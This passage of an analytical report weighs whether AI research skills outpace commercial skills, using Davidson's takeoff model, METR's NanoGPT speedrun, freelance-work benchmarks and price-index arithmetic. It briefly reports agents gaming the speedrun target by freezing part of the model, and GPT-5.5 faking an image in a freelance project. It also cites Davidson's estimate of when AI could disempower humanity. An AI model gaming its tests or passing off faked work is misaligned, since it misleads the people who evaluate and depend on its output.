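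Reed's argument works best for the examples he picks, such as closing a funding round, negotiating with the Houthis and becoming president. It is much weaker for most traded cognitive services, because his exception for coding also covers other work whose product is text. The internet contains a great many finished translations alongside the originals. It also contains plenty of advertising copy, though usually without the sales figures that would show which copy worked. Customer support fits his argument better, because companies keep their transcripts private, but a laboratory could buy them. Missing practice data is a good reason to doubt that an automated AI researcher could run a large company, but a poor reason to doubt that it could translate a manual.

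Automated AI researchers would also take over the week of engineering behind each training exercise. They could build millions of exercises, but the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. They could compare a model's translations with published ones, but would have little to compare a sales strategy with.

Reed's SWE-bench example also weakens his argument because it comes from coding, which he treats as the field with the best data. If automatic graders give misleading results there, AI researchers could also misjudge improvements to AI itself. AI research would then face the same problem that, in Reed's argument, holds back other fields.

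There is a similar difficulty with Reed's claim that efficiency gains have come mostly from better data, not better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge for the same view, and cite a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues against the idea that data will become a bottleneck. If Reed is right, a research loop would need a steady supply of new data. Some past gains, such as those from filtering poor text out of the training data, look like one-off improvements. But AI might still produce more of the exercises used in later training, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

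### How research gains could spill over

Many algorithmic improvements help with more than one kind of work. A form of sparse attention that reduces the compute needed to read long documents helps with long contracts as much as with long research logs. A more efficient training method lowers the cost of training a model in any skill for which the laboratory has data.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a larger spillover that might also deal with the missing data. An AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Narrow progress would then quickly broaden. A new support agent can learn by reading the manual, watching a colleague and taking calls for a week, without studying a million old transcripts. AI that learned the same way would need access to a workplace, but not a large stock of records.

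Reed anticipates this, and doubts that AI researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could give a model an unfamiliar game, an obscure programming language or the manual for a machine it had never encountered, and measure how quickly it improved. These tests would leave out much of what makes jobs difficult, such as unwritten goals, but the new algorithm would only have to learn faster than the old one. Reed's argument about the delay is stronger, because even a fast learner has to start a job before it can learn from it.

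Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives another reason why skills might arrive together. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job requires 90 of them, and splitting up a job is so awkward that a company can't automate any of it until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, companies can start automating almost every job at about the same time, shortly before AI can do all 100 tasks.

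AI wouldn't learn tasks in a random order if laboratories concentrated on research. But even if it learned all 90 research tasks first, any other job would share at least 80 of its 90 tasks with research, which is exactly enough for companies to start automating it. By the time AI could do research without people, it could do part of every other job. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each job needs 90 of the 100 basic tasks, a number Davidson chose for illustration. If each job needed only half of them, two jobs might have none in common.

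### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson wrote the report's main model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to quantify how AI automates research and the rest of the economy. In the model, AI can do more tasks when it is trained with more computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much of this adjusted computing power as training AI to do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by what people earn for doing them.

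AI takes over a task when somebody has done a large enough training run and there are enough chips to run replacements for everyone who does it. Davidson applies these two conditions to research on AI software, research on chips, and the production of goods and services.

The same degree of automation still affects research and world output differently. In the simplest version of the model, software research effort is L^(1 − *f*) × C^*f*, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the adjusted computing power used to run AI researchers, and *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. World output also depends on buildings and machines, to which Davidson gives half the weight. Suppose that adjusted computing power grows 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks in both research and the wider economy. AI then adds 25 percentage points to the growth rate of research effort but only 12.5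 to that of world output. Research would grow faster than the economy even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work. Despite this gap, the price of the cognitive work that AI had learned to do could fall.

In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates what share of AI R&D tasks AI will have automated by the time it could readily automate 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. His conservative guess is 20%, which would make AI R&D progress about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess is 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

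So automation of research is level with automation of the economy in one case and twice as far along in the other. Neither case is close to AI that can do research and little else. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, if companies used it.

The lead also affects how long a takeoff appears to last. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to 100% in less than three years. He gives about a 30% chance that it will go from 20% to 100% of AI R&D that quickly. The economy's takeoff looks faster because AI is already speeding up research when that takeoff begins.

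Davidson thinks AI could become very powerful while the economy hardly changes. He gives about a 15% chance, which he calls especially uncertain, that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, though he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them by then. His reasons for the 15% are that progress might be very fast, companies might be slow to adopt AI, and laboratories might prefer improving their models to selling them. None of these reasons depends on AI being good at research but bad at ordinary work.

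## Do research skills and commercial skills rise together in tested AI systems?

Researchers now test AI systems on both AI research and paid work, which lets us ask whether the same systems get better at both. The results are hard to compare because each test has its own standard. Doing well may mean matching an ordinary freelancer on one test and some of the most skilled engineers in a field on another.

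### Research that a computer can score

The older tests of AI research use tasks that a program can score. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares AI agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build predictive models, and compares agents with the people on the leaderboards. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published papers. On RE-Bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, according to METR's (2026) study of what agents can achieve for a given sum of money.

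METR took its task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The goal is clear and each attempt is easy to check. Some of the ideas also work on larger models. One of them, Muon, is a training method invented for the speedrun and now widely used.

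METR estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. To estimate human performance, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each past record. People seem to need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

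To test research skills, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip costs, and started them from a record set in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. Opus 4.8 finished with a gain of about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4% at the estimated human rate.

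The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, impressed the maintainer, but most of the agents' changes were small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models. A few exploited the exact target, for instance by freezing part of the model just before the model reached it.

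The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend on how much a person would spend to achieve the same improvement. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, but METR left the cost of chips out of the human estimate because contestants spent little on them. One contestant said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", though that may not hold for models much larger than the one contestants trained. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun, which would make the models look better than they are.

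Agents have done better on some other measurable tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several 2026 projects that reported agents beating human experts or baselines. One used weaker models to train stronger ones, and another ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a NanoGPT model. So agents can beat people at parts of AI research when the goal is to improve a number, even if METR's agents became poor value after a few thousand dollars.

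### Research without a score

Much of AI research has no numerical score for an agent to improve, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific meetings. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and because peer review is noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that repeating the process would reject about half of the accepted ones.

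They propose "shadow evaluations" instead, in which an agent is given the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

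For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use, further credit for chips, and access to the web. It did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faults in its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The human team fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

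The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Both runs ended with more than half the AI budget unspent.

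A separate AI agent also reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have favoured their own way of answering the question, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research, which is a larger uncertainty. If most progress comes from raising measurable scores, the speedrun is the better guide and poor judgement is less of an obstacle.

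Few of the failures had much to do with machine learning. The agents exceeded the page limit, wrote so densely that the reviewers struggled to find the point, misjudged how much time they had, and stuck with plans that weren't working. A company that commissioned a market report would complain about the same things. This favours Erdil and Barnett's view that research depends on many of the abilities that other office work requires.

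### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the closest of these tests to a market. It contains 240 projects supplied by freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, such as floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI agent attempts each project using the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate".

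When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

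Some of the rise since 2025 may reflect better testing conditions. Agents now get more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back. In July, Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. But these differences are unlikely to account for a sixteenfold increase.

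The index leaves out some work that matters for a cognitive-service price index. It excludes projects that involve talking to clients, so it doesn't cover customer support, which has the second-largest wage bill of the traded occupations compared earlier.

OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the labour market but uses tidier tasks. Human raters compare an AI's answer to a professional assignment with a professional's answer, and they preferred Claude Opus 4.1's in 47% of cases (Windfall Trust, *Brief #1*). At the time, no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the freelance projects. Windfall Trust suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions explain part of the difference, since real clients often leave a lot unsaid. OpenAI has since built a second version, with longer assignments, for internal use. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it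 than GPT-6 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, covers both tests and a third. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

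A newer test, Agents' Last Exam, has 122 tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. The 11 tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

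### The same models on both kinds of test

Four models have results on both the NanoGPT speedrun and the Remote Labor Index.

| Model | Expenditure horizon on NanoGPT | Automation rate on freelance projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Between $600 and $3,300 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | 8.3% |

Models that did better at speeding up training also tended to do better at freelance work. The last two models benefited from the improved freelance set-up, and four models are too few to show how closely the skills are connected. But the table shows no sign of AI improving at research without also improving at paid work.

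A later pair of models fits the same pattern. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the automation rate for freelance work rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The freelance result rose more, but commercial skills didn't necessarily improve faster, because a score can rise sharply when many of a test's tasks are slightly too hard for the old model and very little when most are either easy or far too hard.

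The relationship is less consistent among models on sale at the same time. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, Fable 5.2 came ahead of GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2%). But Carbon came first on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%.

A single test that mixes research and commercial fields also gives uneven results. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including AI self-improvement, law, finance and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the test but is bad at software engineering.

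Tests of paid work also give conflicting results. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra earned only about 0.3 points more partial credit than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, although the Fable score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. If two tests of paid work can differ this much, a difference between a research test and a commercial one is poor evidence that research and commercial skills are separate.

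Opus 4.8's results suggest that criticism helps it more with freelance work than with research. The Center for AI Safety found that the second agent's criticism improved the results in the freelance tests, but in the shadow evaluations the model received plenty of criticism and made little use of it. An agent told that a floor plan lacks a measurement can add it, whereas answering a reviewer's objection that the data are contrived in effect requires a new project.

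### Comparing the length of tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was an earlier attempt to put different kinds of work on one scale. It estimated AI "time horizons" on nine existing benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half the time. In some fields, AI could only replace people on tasks lasting seconds to minutes. METR still thought that horizons in those fields might grow to days or weeks within five years, though many of its estimates extrapolated beyond the benchmarks' task lengths.

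METR regularly updates a series for frontier models, based on its own tasks. The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the freelance projects and found that success didn't fall as human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

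Freelance work therefore has no meaningful time horizon to compare with the one for coding, so nobody can use the difference to say that research is, for instance, six months ahead. Expenditure horizons might allow a better comparison, because both a laboratory and a freelancer's client could express an AI's value in money. But METR's method needs a score that improves smoothly with effort, and a client only accepts or rejects the work.

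### Is there one general ability?

If a single underlying ability explained most differences between AI models, models with better research skills would also have better commercial skills. Epoch's Capabilities Index is built on roughly that assumption. It uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and places every model on the same scale.

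In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tied for the highest general score, and Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. The two models with the higher general score also did better at freelance work.

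A general ability would produce this pattern, but other things would too. Suppose five successive models take two tests, one of AI research and one of office work. The scores are invented.

| Model | Research test | Office test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 60 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Someone could predict a new model's office score well from its research score, provided the model was made in the same way as the old ones. The correlation doesn't show why the scores rose together. Research skill may depend on the same abilities as office work, or the developer may have spent more on training each time and included more practice at both.

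Now suppose the developer starts from model E and spends all its further effort on research. The resulting model, F, scores 80 on the research test and still only 60 on the office test. A line fitted to the first five models would have predicted an office score above 90. Yet the correlation across all six models is still 0.88. A study of the whole group could therefore report a strong general ability even if the newest model were a research specialist, which is the narrow case that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

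Outsiders might never see model F, because most public tests use models that companies have released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI blogger thezvi writes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 (Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards), and that this version was stronger at AI R&D than the one Anthropic released. He doesn't say how much stronger, and the early version was still very different from a system that can only do research. But it means a laboratory's best model for research isn't necessarily one the public can test or buy.

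### Which version of the mismatch survives?

These results count against the claim that research and commercial skills are separate, because no generation of models improved on research tests while its scores on paid work stayed flat. But the results come from general-purpose models, which companies train to sell, so they can't show what would happen if a laboratory stopped caring about customers.

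Commercial or research skills may come first, but the tests don't show which. Claude Opus 4.1 could compete with professionals on GDPval when it couldn't speed up NanoGPT training at all, which suggests that commercial skills arrived earlier. But GDPval's tasks were well specified, while the NanoGPT speedrun required improving on the work of specialists who had already made training more than 20 times faster. Research skills look further ahead when narrow research tasks are compared with complete freelance projects. In 2026, agents beat experts at some research tasks with a numerical goal but still failed most freelance projects.

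Any lead that AI research skills have over commercial skills may be short. The best automation rate on freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. At that pace, a six-month lead would be large.

The best-supported difference is in how much reliability each use of AI requires. Models often do most of a job but not all of it. Gemini 4 Carbon earns 77.4% of the available credit on Agents' Last Exam but completes only 45.9% of the tasks, and the models that met two-thirds of Epoch's criteria still weren't good enough to replace Epoch's staff. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

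Unreliable work can still be valuable if the successes are easy to pick out. If an AI succeeds in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A client who wants one floor plan doesn't want to inspect ten, but a laboratory trying to make training faster can run all ten attempts and keep the fastest. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants on the way to its 1% gain.

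Software can't yet reliably inspect the work for that client. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only somebody who opened the 3D model would have noticed. AI could therefore speed up some research before it can replace the freelancers in the index, even if it is no more skilled at research than at their work.

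This advantage applies only to research that has a trustworthy test that is easy to run. Opus 4.8 had no such test when it chose hypotheses and interpreted results in the shadow evaluations, and its research failed. Some traded work, such as routine coding, has such a test, so the need for reliability doesn't clearly separate research from commercial work.

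## How would better AI pass into the price of cognitive services?

An AI system that passes a test of paid work will lower people's pay only if four more things happen. It has to do the buyer's own task to the standard the buyer needs. Its work, including checking and correction, has to cost less than a person's. Enough buyers have to switch to it. And the switch has to leave people with so little work that they accept lower rates for what remains.

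The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show how the second step can fail after the first has partly succeeded. If Claude Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 budget on every project, its 15.8% success rate would have put the cost of each acceptable project at about $950, not counting the time someone spends identifying the acceptable ones. The median freelancer charged $200. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would put the cost per acceptable project at about $360.

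Adoption is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

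The last step depends on how workers respond. Suppose buyers want 10% fewer hours of human translation at the old rate. Pay then falls by roughly 10% divided by the sum of the elasticities of demand and supply, which measure how strongly buyers order more hours and translators offer fewer as the rate falls. If both elasticities are one, pay falls by about 5%. If translators can easily move to other work, so that the supply elasticity is four, pay falls by only 2% and most of the shock shows up as lost jobs.

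An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. AI can do 60% of translation work. For half of that, or 30% of the total, it is cheaper than a human translator even after the cost of checking its output. A third of the buyers of that work have switched to AI, so human translators lose 10% of their hours and their pay falls by 5%. If another third switch the following year, pay falls by about as much again, even if AI hasn't improved. Prices can therefore fall because buyers are still adopting an older model.

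### A translator and an AI that makes mistakes

The need to check AI output can keep human pay up for a long time and then stop doing so quite suddenly. *When will AI transform the economy*, a LessWrong post by a software engineer writing as andreinfante, gives the example of a firm that translates non-fiction books. A human translator charges $60 an hour and takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, for a total of $18,000. An AI can draft the translation for next to nothing, and the same translator can check the draft against the original in 100 hours, for $6,000, plus the time to redo whatever is wrong. Or the firm can publish the draft unchecked and lose an expected $50 of future business for each bad sentence.

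The table shows the firm's costs at different error rates, assuming that redoing a bad sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch. The last column gives the highest hourly rate at which checking the draft would still cost the firm less than publishing it unchecked.

| Sentences the AI gets wrong | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Cheapest choice at $60 an hour | Human hours per book | Highest rate worth paying a checker |
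|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20,400 | $200,000 | Translator alone | 300 | Not needed |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | AI with checking | 250 | $500 |
| 20% | $9,600 | $50,000 | AI with checking | 160 | $313 |
| 5% | $6,900 | $12,500 | AI with checking | 115 | $109 |
| 2% | $6,360 | $5,000 | AI alone | 0 | $47 |
| 1% | $6,180 | $2,500 | AI alone | 0 | $24 |
| 0.1% | $6,018 | $250 | AI alone | 0 | $2.50 |

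Using the AI wastes money if it gets more than two-thirds of its sentences wrong. Once the error rate falls below that, there is immediate downward pressure on the price of translating a book. At an error rate of 20%, a translator who works without AI has to match a cost of $9,600, which means accepting $32 an hour.

Her colleague who checks AI drafts may still earn $60. Each book now needs 160 hours of human work instead of 300, so translators stay fully employed only if publishers commission nearly twice as many books. Total hours of human work go up if the elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning that a 1% cut in the price of a translation brings in more than 1% more orders. As andreinfante points out, something like this happened to programmers when compilers greatly reduced the labour in each program and demand for programmers grew enormously.

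So in this middle range, an index of human translation prices would fall by almost half if it tracked the price per word, but might stay flat or rise if it tracked hourly pay.

Once the error rate drops below about 2.6%, checking at $60 an hour costs more than the errors it prevents. New orders don't bring back work for the checkers, because at that rate checking isn't worth buying for any book. They can keep the work only by charging less, and the most they can charge falls as the AI improves. An hour of checking is still worth more than $60 after the error rate falls tenfold from 50% to 5%, but its value halves when the error rate falls from 2% to 1%.

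The thresholds depend on the cost of a mistake, and andreinfante admits that the $50 figure is arbitrary. If a wrong sentence costs $500, as it might in a contract, the firm keeps paying for checking until the AI gets fewer than about one sentence in 400 wrong. If it costs $5, as it might in a product listing, checking is never worth the money, and the firm switches directly from the translator to the unchecked AI once the AI gets 28% of sentences right. If prices fall because of AI, they should therefore fall first for text in which mistakes cost little.

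The stages would be less distinct in real work, because some sentences are harder than others, people miss errors, and a translation can be mediocre without being wrong. But self-driving cars went through a similarly long middle stage. Waymo had a car that could drive demonstration routes in 2010, and it took about fifteen years to remove the safety driver. An outsider who tracked only drivers' pay during that time would have learned little about how much the software had improved.

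### Why automation can raise pay

In the translation example, checking a draft takes the same skill as translating. But in many jobs, the tasks left after automation take more or less skill than the job did before, and this can affect pay more than the share of the job that was automated.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Both jobs involved many routine tasks that software could take over, but the outcomes were opposite. The figures below, for 1980 and 2018, come from their paper *Expertise* (2025), on which the essay is based. Wages are adjusted for inflation.

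| Occupation | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 | Change in wage | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software automated. It automated accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that required training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, so wages rose. For inventory clerks, the software automated the tasks that had required the most training and left counting and stocking. Many more people could then do the job, and their competition lowered wages.

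The argument assumes that the tasks in a job are bundled, so a worker must be able to do all the remaining ones. If an employer could give the hard problems to one person and the filing to another, removing the filing would not make the first person any scarcer.

They tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by the words in its description instead of judging each task by hand. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and appears mostly in one field, as the terms of plumbing or ornithology do. When the expertise that an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall. The wage result is a correlation, and they concede that the employment result has another possible cause, which is that more productive accounting clerks may have met all the demand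 for their work.

The contrast between the clerks is a problem for a price index. An index that weights the two occupations by their 1980 wage bills, assuming equal hours per worker, rises by about 25% by 2018. Someone using it to detect automation would have concluded that computers hadn't affected clerks. Wages also rise for other reasons, so automation needn't account for the whole increase, but the index can rise even as software takes over much of the work.

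Part of a rise in average pay can come from lower-paid workers losing their jobs. If five bookkeepers earn $20 an hour, five earn $40, and software replaces the lower-paid five, average pay rises from $30 to $40 even though nobody got a raise. An index can avoid this mistake by tracking the price of a fixed piece of work, such as translating a thousand words of a standard contract, instead of the average pay of the remaining workers.

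AI could raise pay for some workers in an occupation and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson expect coding tools to take over senior software engineers' boilerplate and routine debugging, leaving them more time for design and probably raising their pay. For junior engineers, writing code that works is the expert part of the job, so their pay is likely to fall, and more people who know what they want to build but lack technical training may enter the field. Average pay across all programmers could stay flat while senior pay rose and junior pay fell.

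The direction can also change over time. Amazon's inventory systems first removed the parts of warehouse work that required thought, and its robots may now remove the simple parts, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. The effect on translators depends largely on which sentences the AI gets wrong. If it handles everything except puns and legal terms, checkers will have to be better than today's average translator. But if its mistakes are obvious to anyone who reads the finished text, a publisher can hire checkers who don't know the original language.

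### A large fall with a small weight

A collapse in one service's price may hardly affect an index, because each service contributes its weight multiplied by its price change. In this invented example, all other prices stay the same.

| Service | Weight in the index | Change in its price | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research work | 0.1% | −90% | −0.09% |
| Routine coding | 10% | −30% | −3% |

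The price of research work falls three times as far as the price of coding, but its effect on the index is about a thirty-third as large. Even if AI made research free, the index would fall by only 0.1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation in freelance rates. The invented weights exaggerate the imbalance, but it is real. Computer and information research scientists are paid about one forty-fourth as much in total as software developers.

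A broad price index would therefore reflect an AI research loop almost entirely through the loop's effect on the prices of other work. Giving research more weight in the index would help only if research had a market price, and most of it doesn't.

Updating the weights causes a further problem. If the price of translation falls by 90% and people order the same amount, spending on it falls by 90% too. An index that resets its weights each year to match spending will then give translation about a tenth of its old weight, so the next price fall will have little effect on the index. Keeping the old weights avoids this, but after a few years of rapid change they no longer match what people spend.

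### Chips that laboratories keep for themselves

So far the AI has been available to anyone who wanted to buy it, but a laboratory has to decide how much to sell. The chips that run a model for a translation agency could instead run experiments or AI systems that do research. If the laboratory keeps the chips for research, it sells less AI or charges more for it, and people outside the laboratory who compete with AI face less competition from it.

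Anthropic's accounts suggest that the amounts are large. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus. At least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about 50% a year earlier. The prospectus describes conditions in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", so Anthropic was turning business away or at least making it wait.

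These figures overstate how much Anthropic withholds. Much of the 66% trains models that the company will later sell, and the prospectus doesn't disclose how Anthropic divides its chips between uses. Outside prices also depend on how much AI is for sale, and a lab can sell more in total while selling a smaller share of its computing power. Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion over the year, and its revenue grew fourteenfold.

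Holding back chips would protect some workers much more than others. Suppose it costs $10 to run the AI that drafts a book's translation. If scarce chips raised that to $100, the draft would still cost little compared with the $6,000 spent on checking it, and translators would gain nothing. An agent that works for hours on a software project might cost $150 to run, as it could in the freelance tests. If that rose tenfold, the client would probably hire a person instead. However, a rival laboratory with a similar model and spare chips could take the customers the first one turned away.

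### The need to sell

Chips cost money, which gives laboratories a reason to do the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop: better AI increases output, which pays for more chips and data, and those improve AI further. Output can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and they think the loop is clearly already at work in the second sense. The loop can speed up AI before the wider economy changes much.

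They derive a condition for AI progress to accelerate with this loop included:

research loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research > 1.

The first term is the software loop. The second covers training chips and data, and the third covers chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. The condition assumes that spending on all of these grows in line with revenue.

In an invented case, the research loop contributes 0.75, too little to accelerate progress by itself. A 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.2%, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 1.5%, so the second term is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. With similar assumptions, the third might be 0.15. The total is then 1.2, and progress accelerates. If the laboratory stopped selling its models, both revenue terms would disappear and the total would fall to 0.75, unless investors replaced the lost income.

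A laboratory in this position has to sell, and the more capable its models are, the more human work they can compete with. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect puts its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. Anthropic couldn't earn much of that by selling only to programmers.

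But this kind of acceleration depends on buying more chips, so it isn't a software-only takeoff. The need for revenue is weakest when the research loop exceeds one by itself, which is the case an outsider watching prices would most like to detect.

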